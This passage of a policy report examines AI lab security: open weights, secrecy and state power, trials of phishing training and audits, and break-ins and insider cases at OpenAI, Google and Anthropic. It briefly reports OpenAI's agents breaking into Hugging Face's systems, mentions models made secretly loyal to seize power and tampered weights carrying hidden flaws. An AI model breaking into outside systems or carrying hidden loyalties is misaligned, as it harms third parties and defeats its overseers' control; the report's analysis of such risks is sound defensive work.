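The letter opposes restrictions on published models, but it doesn't suggest that labs should guard unpublished ones badly. OpenAI and Google signed it while keeping their best weights closed. Its relevance to strict security is indirect. If anyone can download a model nearly as good as the best one, a thief who steals the best one gains only the difference. Sytsma (2026) adds in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that the cost of reproducing a capability tends to fall once a lab has demonstrated it. Both effects make expensive security less valuable,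 though they matter less if the newest models can do something dangerous that the open ones can't.

Even developers of open models need to protect their weights before release, so that they can finish safety tests and still decide not to publish. California's law reflects this by requiring labs to describe how they secure unreleased weights.

Once a developer releases a model's weights, keeping them secret no longer matters, but protecting them from tampering does. An attacker who replaced the official download with an altered copy could plant a hidden flaw in the systems of thousands of users. The developer can prevent much of this by digitally signing the file so that anyone who downloads it can check that it is genuine.

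User logs need the same protection whether or not a model's weights are public, so the open-weight argument is no reason to exempt a company from guarding the logs it holds. DeepSeek, an open-weight developer, exposed its users' chats in January 2025, and those chats were no less private because its models were public. A developer that only publishes model files and never runs the model for others may hold no chats, in which case general data-security law would require little of it.

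### Secrecy and power

The letter's signatories worry about a few companies controlling the best models, but state supervision could concentrate that control further. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, argues that a national project to build superintelligence would need far stricter security than the labs have now, and that Silicon Valley's habit of moving fast is incompatible with the task. In such a project, a few vetted people might control the world's most capable model while the public and most legislators knew little about what it could do.

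Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, argue that exclusive access to very capable AI could help a small group in a company or government seize power. One way would be to build models that are secretly loyal to that group. They also recommend strong security because it makes it harder to tamper with a model unnoticed.

The June export order shows why critics distrust private dealings between a lab and the state. Anthropic said the order gave no specific details of the security concern. The company believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). "Alignment" could mean better protection against hackers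 or a change in how the model answers political questions.

The government issued that order under existing export powers, so keeping lab security weak would not have prevented it. But strict security could give officials more influence over labs. If a lab needed the government to vet its staff, for example, an official could pressure the lab by delaying approvals.

Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. The law firm Mishcon de Reya objects that this treats AI as dangerous only in the wrong state's hands. The firm says this view may be correct as US policy but isn't a safety argument. Someone who distrusts every government has reason to worry about both theft by a foreign government and control by their own.

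However, weak security is a poor way to spread power. When an intelligence service steals a model, it can keep the copy secret and use it without answering to anyone outside its own government. Such a theft may add only one more powerful owner, whereas publishing the weights gives everyone access.

A law could also require a lab to protect the weights strongly while publishing what the model can do, how it performed in safety tests and who may use it for what. Independent auditors and legislators could see more than the public, and the lab could require someone outside the chief executive's control to approve sensitive changes to the model. These measures would be harder to combine with strict compartments for know-how, because the people best placed to notice an abuse might not be allowed to see enough of the work.

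## Do staff training and audits prevent breaches?

The evidence that staff training and audits reduce breaches is thin, although lawmakers have often required them on that assumption. Most of the good studies are about phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive message to get someone's password or access to their computer.

Many employers test their staff by sending harmless imitations of phishing messages. An employee who clicks the link fails the test and usually lands on a web page that explains the mistake. Because thousands of people receive the same message, researchers can compare those who had training with those who didn't.

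### Three large trials

Three large trials randomly assigned staff to training or no training, so any difference between the groups beyond chance should come from the training. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) studied a company with logistics, finance and transport businesses. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) studied UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) studied an American financial technology firm.

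| Trial | Staff and period | Training | Trained staff compared with untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lain and colleagues | More than 14,000 people; eight emails over 15 months | An optional web page after a failed test, for half the staff | 3,593 clicks against 3,087 |
| Ho and colleagues | 19,789 people; eight monthly emails in 2023 | One of four web pages after a failed test | A failure rate 1.7 percentage points lower on average |
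| Rozema and Davis | 12,511 people; one email each, after training that began in December 2024 | Compulsory videos beforehand, with or without exercises | 10.5% clicked, against 9.8% |

The San Diego trial is the most informative because it had large groups and tested several kinds of training. People in the control group who clicked saw an ordinary error message. Those in the other groups who clicked saw a training page, which was either plain text or a question-and-answer exercise, and was either general or about the specific email that had just fooled them. No version was consistently the best.

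The wording of the phishing email had far more effect on click rates than the training did. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about an Outlook password, while about 31% clicked on one about vacation policy. By the eighth month, 56% of the staff had clicked at least once.

The small benefit nearly disappears if the attacker needs only one victim. With 50 recipients who each decide independently, cutting the click rate from 10% to 8.3% lowers the chance of at least one click from 99.5% to 98.7%.

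In the earlier trial by Lain and colleagues, the trained half of the staff did worse, perhaps partly because the training page reassured them. In a questionnaire, 43% of the respondents who remembered seeing the page said it made them feel safe, and 40% thought it meant the company was protecting them from bad emails. But reading the page was optional, so the result is weak evidence about compulsory courses.

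Rozema and Davis tested a compulsory course and found no significant effect on clicks or on reports to the security team. The trial's main weakness is that its control group had only 462 people, because the firm needed most employees to complete their annual training on time. By a rough calculation, the true difference could be between about two points in favour of training and three and a half against it, so the trial can't rule out a benefit as small as the one in San Diego. Trained staff also seemed to do better on the hardest emails and worse on easy ones. The researchers dismissed this pattern, although by their own figures it was statistically significant by the usual test. With so few untrained people, the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

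*Does Phishing Training Work?* (2025), an earlier poster by the same researchers, claimed that interactive training raised reporting by 37%. In the full study, the share of staff who reported rose from 8.9% to 9.9%, which could easily be chance.

None of these trials took place at an AI lab. Lain and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results apply to companies full of IT specialists. A lab's engineers may be harder to fool than a hospital's nurses, but training would then have less room to help.

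### More hopeful results

Some other studies report much larger benefits. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 companies for a year. Those who failed a test and completed the follow-up training were on average 70% less likely to repeat the mistake. Help Net Security's *What keeps phishing training from fading over time* (2025) notes that all the companies belonged to one European group, and that the staff knew about the tests and may have been unusually cautious.

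A figure like 70% means little without a comparison group of people who failed and had no training, because most people who click once don't click the next time anyway. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 rounds of tests on 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020. About 20% of those who clicked on one email also clicked on the next, compared with about 9% of those who hadn't clicked.

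Most of the gap exists because some people are more prone to clicking than others. After allowing for this, Hydari and colleagues estimated that clicking and seeing the training page raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Everyone who clicked saw a page, so the data can't show what would have happened without one.

Pages that explained how scams play on feelings and snap judgements, or that urged people to report suspicious messages, largely removed the increase. Pages that marked up the clues in the email made it slightly worse. Each page was paired with a particular email, so the researchers had only 17 combinations to compare. The finding is inconclusive, but it is a good reason to run a randomised trial of reporting instructions.

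### Why finishing a course changes so little

*Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) combined 69 studies and found that training improved knowledge, attitudes and similar measures by about one standard deviation, a large effect. The estimated effect on behaviour was about a third as large, and its margin of error included zero. The search for studies ended in August 2023, according to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs*, so it missed the San Diego and fintech trials.

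This gap exists partly because people at work barely look at the training material. In San Diego, more than half of the sessions on the training pages ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of them. Volunteers in one laboratory study, by comparison, spent 15 minutes on their training. An employee who opens a fake invoice is trying to pay a bill, so the training page interrupts their work.

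People who finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of failing later than people who were given one and didn't finish. Ho and colleagues think the exercise itself may have helped, because people who finished a plain text page showed no such benefit. But people willing to answer every question may already be more careful, whereas finishing a text page takes little more than scrolling to a button.

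Compulsory courses avoid the problem of people closing the page. UC San Diego Health also requires a yearly online course, and staff who had completed it in the past month failed the tests about as often as those who were overdue. Because nearly everyone had taken the course at some point, this comparison would miss a benefit that lasted for years. However, earlier research suggests that what people learn fades within one to five months.

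Auditors usually check the training duty by looking at who has completed the course. Completion is easy to record but is a weak predictor of how staff will behave. Click rates in phishing tests are a poor substitute because the employer chooses the emails. A company that sends only password messages like the one in San Diego can report a failure rate below 2%, even if a third of its staff would click on a more tempting email.

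### Hardware keys and other technical measures

A hardware login key is a small device that an employee plugs in or taps when logging in. It produces a cryptographic response tied to the address of the website requesting it, so a response made for a fake login page won't work on the real one. Six-digit codes sent by text message lack this protection, so an employee who types one into a fake page gives the attacker a code that works on the real site.

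A wave of attacks in 2022 was close to a natural experiment. The attackers texted employees links to fake login pages and compromised 9,931 accounts at more than 130 organisations. They got into Twilio, a communications company, with stolen employee logins. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, said three of its employees had also entered their passwords, but the attackers couldn't log in because every employee had to use a hardware key.

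Google reported a similar result in 2018, saying that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it began requiring security keys in early 2017. Both accounts come from the companies themselves, neither is a controlled trial, and Google sells such keys. Still, the effect is far larger than any that training has achieved, and engineers understand why the keys work. Ho and colleagues suggest that keys, and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct site, may offer a better return than training.

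Simple warnings may help too. Lain and colleagues put a notice at the top of some test emails to say that the message looked suspicious, and people who saw it clicked much less often. A longer notice listing the reasons worked no better. But the company put these warnings only on its tests. In ordinary use, some would appear on genuine messages, and staff might learn to ignore them.

Security keys don't stop every kind of attack. An attacker can persuade a help desk to register a new key, or use malware to take over a session after the employee has logged in. An engineer who wants to sell model weights already has a valid key. Training might help with the help-desk attack, since the worker has to know when to refuse.

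### Training for particular jobs, and drills

The trials mostly tested general awareness training, which gives everyone much the same advice. A custodian of model weights needs different training, and might practise refusing a senior colleague who asks her to approve an export without the required second signature. An abuse investigator who reads user logs might learn to share evidence of fraud without copying the whole conversation.

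No field trial seems to have tested job-specific training for people who handle weights or chat logs, but some indirect evidence favours it. Lain and colleagues found that the most vulnerable employees were those who used computers every day for repetitive tasks in a single specialised program, so a course that treats all staff alike probably misjudges some of them. An employer can also test job-specific training more directly, by sending the people who handle weights or logs an improper request and seeing whether they approve it.

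However, singling people out for extra training doesn't necessarily work. Gordon and colleagues studied an American health care system that sent employees who had failed at least five phishing tests to a compulsory intensive course. These employees still failed more often than their colleagues afterwards. The course may have helped a little, since the researchers compared them with the rest of the staff and not with repeat clickers who hadn't taken it.

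Offering rewards hasn't made phishing training very effective. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), Lain and colleagues found that training produced small improvements. According to Ho and colleagues, emails that simply warned of consequences for failing a future test worked just as well. They take this to mean that most of the benefit comes from the reminder.

Incident drills are meant to limit the damage from a breach rather than prevent one. A lab might stage an alarm at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, showing data leaving the servers that hold its weights, and time how long the staff on duty take to cut the connection. In IBM's 2023 survey of breached companies, those with high levels of incident planning and testing lost about $1.5 million less per breach than those with low levels. Companies that can afford regular drills probably also have better equipment and more staff, so the drills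 may not account for the whole difference.

The evidence is better for making attacks easy to report. Lain and colleagues gave 21,000 employees a button for reporting suspicious emails. About 10% of the reports on test emails arrived within five minutes of delivery, and at least 30% within half an hour. In the last five months of the trial, employees' reports uncovered 252 large phishing campaigns. Automatic sorting left the IT department only about 1.5 reported emails a day to examine by hand. Staff kept reporting throughout the 15 months, and those who were told they had been right reported more.

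Reporting a phishing email early can protect colleagues who haven't opened it yet. In Rozema and Davis's study, 17 test emails drew both clicks and reports, and the first report came before the first click for nine of them. The median lead was only about half an hour, so a security team would need software that quickly removes the message from other inboxes. Training made no clear difference to whether the first report came before the first click.

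### Briefings against spies

AI labs also brief their staff on how spies recruit people. Most of what is known about these briefings comes from the Wall Street Journal report in Mint. OpenAI warns employees that competitors and foreign governments may offer them money, eavesdrop on them in cafes or try to seduce them. It tells them to use privacy screens on public transport and often repeats its advice on Slack. Staff at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings, but the report gives no details.

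OpenAI's briefings include a story about an American diplomat in Russia. A foreign spy service sent a blonde woman with champagne to his hotel room. When he turned her away, it sent a redhead, and then a young man. OpenAI was giving these briefings before federal authorities arrested one of its employees over a recording device in a conference room.

The labs have also hired people who used to do this work for the government. *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times article of 24 November, which reported that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA. OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic has hired from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic said that people using false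 identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more.

No lab appears to have published data on whether these briefings or appointments work. Success is hard to see because an employee who ignores a friendly stranger leaves no record. Randy Watt, whose firm sells security assessments, told the Journal that for every spy a company catches, "there are half a dozen out there", but he gave no count. A lab could at least track how many approaches its staff report and how quickly. It could also pay actors to pose as recruiters and see who reports them, though employees might resent being deceived by their own company.

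KnowBe4 specialises in security training and supplies UC San Diego Health's yearly course, but in 2024 it hired a software engineer who turned out to be a North Korean using a stolen identity. He had passed a background check and four video interviews. Monitoring software caught him when his work laptop began loading malware. One case proves little, but it suggests that a lab worried about false applicants should monitor what new employees do and not rely on interviewers to spot impostors.

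### What reviewers found when they looked at audits

An audit can find a missing safeguard only if the auditor looks for it. In November 2024 the inspector general of HHS reviewed the department's HIPAA audit programme, under which auditors had examined 207 organisations in 2016 and 2017. They had checked only eight of the 180 requirements in the HIPAA rules. Two of the eight came from the Security Rule, and both were administrative. Because the auditors checked no physical or technical safeguards, a hospital with no working access controls on its servers could have passed.

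The inspector general also found that the department didn't make sure the organisations fixed the problems and had no way to tell whether the audits improved security. The department replied that it lacked money and staff.

Even these narrow audits found serious failures. HHS reported in 2020 that only 14% of audited health care providers and insurers were substantially meeting the duty to analyse their security risks, more than a decade after it took effect. Because most of the audited organisations weren't really carrying out the duty, it is also hard to judge its effect by the number of breaches in health care.

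The Pentagon's experience shows how inaccurate security self-assessments can be when nobody checks them. From the end of 2017, contractors holding sensitive but unclassified military information had to meet 110 security requirements, and they reported their own compliance. One of them, MORSECORP, told the Pentagon in January 2021 that it scored 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022 an outside consultant calculated the true score as −142. The company didn't correct its reported score until June 2023, after receiving a subpoena, and in 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the government's claims.

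Cases like this, and the failures government auditors found in 2019, help explain why the Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC. Companies with only basic contract information still assess themselves. Many with more sensitive information need an outside assessment every three years, and government assessors check contractors at the highest level. The Pentagon began putting the requirement into contracts in November 2025 and planned to require outside assessments more widely a year later.

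CMMC is too new to show whether certified contractors lose less data. The record from before CMMC shows that companies sometimes claim safeguards they don't have, and that an outsider can discover this. This evidence supports outside audits much more strongly than signed declarations.

### Do certified companies have fewer breaches?

Several studies have looked for a link between compliance and breaches. Verizon, which investigates thefts of payment card data, said in 2015 that in ten years it had never found a breached company that fully met the card industry's security standard at the time of the breach. This is weaker support for the standard than it sounds, because investigators who arrive after a theft know where to look and can nearly always find some requirement that the company had missed. The retailer Target said it had been certified as compliant in September 2013, about two months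 before thieves began taking data on 40 million payment cards.

The British government says that organisations with the controls in Cyber Essentials, its basic security scheme, make 92% fewer insurance claims. Part of that gap probably exists because companies that volunteer for a security check are likely to have careful managers already, and might have few breaches without the certificate. Such comparisons can also understate the benefit of security controls, because a company with good logs notices intrusions that a careless one misses.

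Research on hospitals suggests that the effect of security spending depends on the motive for it. *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) found that hospitals that invested in security before a breach had fewer failures later, but the effect was weaker when outside pressure had prompted the spending. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) matched more than 5,000 American hospitals with 938 breaches. Buying more security technology was not by itself associated with fewer breaches, and it helped least at hospitals that seemed to adopt it for show. The researchers inferred which hospitals those were from features such as size and age, and did not observe how anyone used the technology.

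Both studies give legislators reason for caution, because a law can require a company to buy a product or commission an audit but can't make its managers care about the result. The studies don't show that mandates have no effect, and even a weakened effect may be worth having.

The best-designed study of a legal duty is about reporting breaches. American states passed their breach notification laws in different years, so *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) could compare each state before and after its law with states that had none yet. It estimated that the laws cut identity theft caused by breaches by about 6%. The figure doesn't show that companies became harder to break into, because victims who hear of a breach can protect themselves, for example by freezing their credit. There is no equivalent way to block the use of stolen model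 weights.

### The forms of each duty with some support

The evidence favours teaching staff how to report an attack and making reporting easy. Job-specific instruction and drills are probably worth doing, because a lab can test whether people follow the procedure. A yearly awareness course may be worth keeping if it is short and cheap, but a regulator shouldn't accept a completion certificate as evidence of security or let a lab offer training in place of hardware keys.

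The evidence for audits is stronger when an outsider chooses what to examine and tests the controls directly. The auditor should also return to check whether the lab has fixed the problems, which HHS failed to ensure.

Nobody seems to have tested whether the written programme helps apart from the controls it describes. It may mainly help the auditor, who needs a list of where the copies of a lab's weights are to check that the lab guards every one. Regular updating is unlikely to help if it means repeating the same course more often, since staff in San Diego gained no further benefit from completing more training sessions. The time would be better spent reviewing who still has access and testing the safeguards again after the systems change.

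## What break-ins and insider cases at AI labs show

The studies of training and audits come from other industries, so the most direct evidence about labs is a few incidents that have become public since 2024. The five best-known cases involved an unidentified outsider, two employees, and two teams of security researchers who broke in and then told the company.

Most of what is known about break-ins and insider cases at AI labs comes from the labs, prosecutors and security firms looking for customers. None of these sources is neutral, and their accounts sometimes conflict.

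### Messages and code open to all staff

In early 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of the company's technology from employees' discussions. The New York Times first reported the breach in July 2024 and said the intruder hadn't reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff and the board in 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed that no customer or partner data had been stolen and that the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

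A Reuters investigation of November 2026, which NDTV carried, adds that the stolen details were about GPT-4. OpenAI said the hacker saw only Slack channels available to the whole company. But an intruder can read such channels from any employee's account, and staff had evidently used them to discuss the company's best model.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have explained publicly how it discovered the intrusion. Limiting access was the duty most directly relevant to the incident, since a lab can decide which employees need to read technical discussions. Training might also have taught researchers what to keep out of open channels. A lab could probably keep a similar incident quiet today, because California's SB 53 doesn't require labs to report stolen know-how.

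The Reuters account suggests that broad internal access was a longstanding worry at OpenAI. According to five people familiar with its practices, anyone with access to the company's code could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared repository, and much of its research documentation was on Slack and GitHub. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it quickly.

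One of the company's researchers at the time, Leopold Aschenbrenner, called his 2023 memo to colleagues "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" and showed it to some board members after the intrusion. Three of Reuters' sources also said OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the isolated environments where researchers test new models. Employees often modified these tools, and the company did not always test the changes.

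OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate code stores with strict access controls, and that the shared store contains neither model weights nor critical details of its models. Both accounts could be true, because some of the complaints date from before OpenAI tightened its controls. According to one source, the executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work in August 2026.

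In July 2026, three researchers at Hacktron, a security start-up, showed that outsiders could still reach OpenAI's shared code store. They broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and used one to reach the store. By their own account in *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026), they started with OpenAI's community forum, which another company hosts, and then exploited a separate weakness in OpenAI's login system. They reached the code store less than 72 hours after their first discovery.

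To prove they had access, the researchers proposed a harmless change to a documentation file, which OpenAI did not accept. They say they read no source code. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI hack*, OpenAI's review found "limited reads" of code changes and information about private code repositories. The same article cites a Wall Street Journal report that the repository holds important algorithmic material but probably not the weights.

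OpenAI fixed its part of the problem about 14 hours after Hacktron's first report. Neither account mentions any alarm at OpenAI before that report. The company paid a $6,500 reward but pointed out that its programme for outside testers explicitly excluded the forum. A lab has good reason not to invite attacks on another company's machines. But the forum was connected to staff accounts, so OpenAI needed another way to test that connection, perhaps by arrangement with the host.

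Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, argues that a company should distinguish what a coding agent can read from what it can change. A single shared store helps agents work across a whole codebase, but it also makes a compromised account harder to contain. In Hacktron's case, the intruders needed approval to change OpenAI's code, but that requirement would not have stopped someone from stealing the code, which only requires reading it.

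Hacktron's operation was also small, with three people using subscriptions to AI tools, which is closer to RAND's OC2 class than to OC3. An older Claude model had failed to produce a working attack on the forum, but a newer one, released the day before the break-in, produced one within hours. This fits the Institute for Progress's prediction that AI will strengthen poorly funded attackers. However, the researchers were specialists who had been studying AI companies for months, so 72 hours understates the work involved.

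### Engineers with valid logins

Linwei Ding was an insider at Google, which hired him in 2019 to work on software for the data centres that train its AI models. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he copied confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. Prosecutors eventually counted more than 1,000 of them. The files contained algorithmic and engineering know-how about Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. Nobody has suggested that they included model weights.

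During this period a Chinese start-up, Rongshu, offered Ding a job as chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own Chinese company. Prosecutors said he told Google about neither the offer nor the company, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. They also said he had an intern use his Google badge so that he would appear to be at the office while he was in China promoting his company.

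The March 2024 indictment describes how Google caught an employee who had been uploading its files. In early December 2023, its security staff noticed him uploading more files while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the material. At the end of the month, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a company. It then cut off his access, searched his activity records and found the earlier uploads.

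Google had the evidence but took about 18 months from the first upload to notice any of it, and for several weeks it seems to have accepted Ding's explanation. Better monitoring would probably have helped more than training, because Ding knew the rules and deliberately evaded them. Training could still have helped his colleagues, since someone who knew that lending a badge is a warning sign might have reported the intern. Tighter access controls might have reduced what he could take, but public accounts don't show how many of the files he needed for his job.

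A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stand. Accounts that describe him as convicted of economic espionage, such as the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, predate that ruling.

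On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months. Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). These penalties don't recover the files, and a sentence of under a year may not deter someone who hopes to build a company on stolen files.

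After Ding's arrest, John Carlin, a former Justice Department official, said that some smaller AI companies he had advised "just haven't thought about it at all". Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) reports that he recommended they start by listing their sensitive data and who can access it. The Safeguards Rule already requires mortgage lenders to do this.

The other insider case is still open. Prosecutors say Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025, hid an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room around 28 September 2026. He has pleaded not guilty.

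OpenAI's staff found the recorder during a routine check on 30 September, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a summary of a Financial Times report. Origo's *Lehallgatóeszközt találtak az OpenAI vezetői irodájában, egy mérnök rejtette el* (2026), which relays the BBC, says OpenAI used its own models to work out how the encrypted device functioned and to identify the employee. Prosecutors say the employee came back on 5 October to check on the device, and that security staff found a similar recorder in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building. Federal agents arrested him on 9 October.

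A prosecutor told the court that investigators have since found 540 recordings on one of the engineer's devices, dozens of them from meetings at OpenAI, as The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports. Prosecutors allege that he had no right to attend many of these meetings, and that at least one was with representatives of a foreign government. They also say he photographed a confidential partnership document and was in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026).

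The indictment accuses him only of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. In November prosecutors told the court they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. They later said they had found trade-secret material on his computer, which doesn't by itself show that he stole it. Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* reports that Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond on 24 November, saying "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now". The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, but the defence plans to ask for a delay.

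Alfozan's lawyer first called the allegations "wholly out of character" and noted that the charge came under a recording law, Mint reported. The defence has since described him as an overly curious tinkerer with no worse intentions, and denies that he had any special or covert ties to the Saudi government. David Rizk, one of his lawyers, expects most or all of the government's concerns to "prove illusory".

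OpenAI says it has seen no sign that anyone accessed source code, weights or customer data. Recorded meetings could still reveal plans and research ideas that aren't in any of these.

The dates in the case reflect less well on OpenAI than the discovery of a recorder after two days. Prosecutors describe more than 160 hours of recordings, some made throughout September. A device that was in one room for two days can't have produced them all. If the figures are right, someone was recording meetings for weeks before anyone noticed.

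The case also supports a warning from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues about internal AI assistants. According to a court filing, Alfozan used an employee AI tool to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. Such a tool needs to refuse questions that employees have no work reason to ask. Its logs also help investigators, and prosecutors seem to have used them as part of their evidence here.

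Other disputes are harder to use as evidence about labs. The US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* announced charges against three engineers accused of conspiring to steal from Google and other companies and of sending data to unauthorised places, including Iran. Google makes phones and processors as well as AI models, so the case may have little to do with its AI work. xAI has also sued an engineer who left for OpenAI, claiming that he took confidential files.

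### A way in through suppliers

Cathedral is a security start-up founded by former staff of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office. In early October 2026, it told Anthropic that it had entered the company's internal systems while taking part in a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Its researchers had spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. They then turned to business software from other companies, and their AI agents found a way in within 12 hours.

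According to Cathedral, the agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages in which staff discussed Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Anthropic said Cathedral did not reach source code or model weights. Anthropic also said that Cathedral did not reach customers' conversations with Claude.

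The two companies disagree about how serious this was and how Cathedral behaved. According to Inc. Russia's summary of the Washington Post's report, Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. Both companies have something to gain, since Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, while Cathedral sells this kind of testing and has since begun working with OpenAI.

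Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's findings and called them serious. He thought they showed a gap in how Anthropic dealt with outside software, and that the company could have done better.

Companies usually assess suppliers through questionnaires, certificates and contracts, which might not uncover a flaw that the supplier doesn't know about. Labs would benefit more from asking what an intruder could reach through each supplier's product and cutting connections the product doesn't need. For example, an intruder who breaks into a sales tool should not be able to reach discussions of unreleased models.

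Anthropic's monitoring partly worked. The company says it noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and cut off access the same day. It also switched off the affected services until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed the flaws, and it says there is no sign that anyone else exploited them. But Cathedral had reached the messages before Anthropic cut off access, and a thief needs only a few minutes to copy a useful one.

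A developer who resigned from Anthropic in September had said publicly that the company was taking unjustified risks by discussing critical work on ordinary messaging services such as Slack, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Пробили захист за 12 годин*. The complaint was similar to the one OpenAI's employees had made.

### The duties that bore on each case

The table gives a rough judgement of how relevant five duties were to each case. The entries on Alfozan assume the prosecutors' account is right.

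| Case | Staff training | Access limits | Supplier review | Monitoring | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI messages, 2023 | Could have kept model details out of open channels | The main weakness: channels open to all staff | No known role | Unknown how OpenAI found out | Could have checked what open channels contained |
| Ding, Google, 2022–23 | Little effect on him; colleagues might have reported the badge | Might have reduced what he took | None | The main weakness: about 18 months before Google noticed | Could have tested whether copying files out raised an alarm |
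| Hacktron, OpenAI, July 2026 | No clear role | A main weakness: one account led to shared code | Relevant: a supplier hosted the forum | No reported alarm before Hacktron's message | Could have tested the link between forum and staff accounts |
| Alfozan, OpenAI, September 2026 | Colleagues might have noticed something | An internal AI tool helped him look up executives' meetings | None | A room check found one recorder; earlier recording went unnoticed | Could have tested the room checks and the AI tool |
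| Cathedral, Anthropic, October 2026 | No clear role | Business tools led to internal messages | The main weakness | Caught some of the activity; access cut the same day | Could have tested connections to suppliers |

Access limits were relevant in all five cases. Better training would probably have prevented none of them, except perhaps the loss of GPT-4 details in 2023. This agrees with the phishing trials, but it doesn't show that training is useless at labs, because the public rarely learns when staff refuse an attacker's request.

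The entries on audits are the most speculative because they judge in hindsight what an auditor could have tested, and an auditor with limited time might have chosen something else. In the two cases involving security researchers, outsiders found weaknesses that the labs had missed, and the labs then fixed them. These cases are reasonable evidence for letting independent testers choose where to look, including in suppliers' systems.

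AI agents with staff-like access have also broken into outside systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, an incident described in Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. Staff training doesn't work on AI agents, so a lab has to rely on limiting and monitoring what they can do.

### How secure the labs are now

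Labs don't publish their security levels, so the available estimates are informal. In her May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart said most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few might have started on parts of SL4, but that others were at a much lower level. She also said researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own machines, including laptops, which RAND's SL2 doesn't allow.

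The two unnamed people cited by the Financial Times gave a similar estimate. Thiergart is well placed to judge because she leads the effort to develop SL5 and talks to the labs' security teams, but she called this her own estimate. It also predates the security drives of 2026 by more than a year.

The five cases neither confirm nor refute these estimates, because the estimates are mainly about weights. A lab could guard its weights at SL3 and still have a Slack conversation stolen. The cases suggest a lower level of security for know-how. A code repository where most engineers could see the details of many unrelated projects falls well short of the divided network in RAND's third level for algorithmic insights.

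### Undetected thefts and failed attempts

The public record leaves out any theft that nobody noticed, and some that the victim never disclosed. More than a year passed before the public learned of the 2023 intrusion, and then only through a newspaper. Suppose that the public knows of K thefts and that a share d of all thefts ever becomes known. The total N is then roughly

N = K / d

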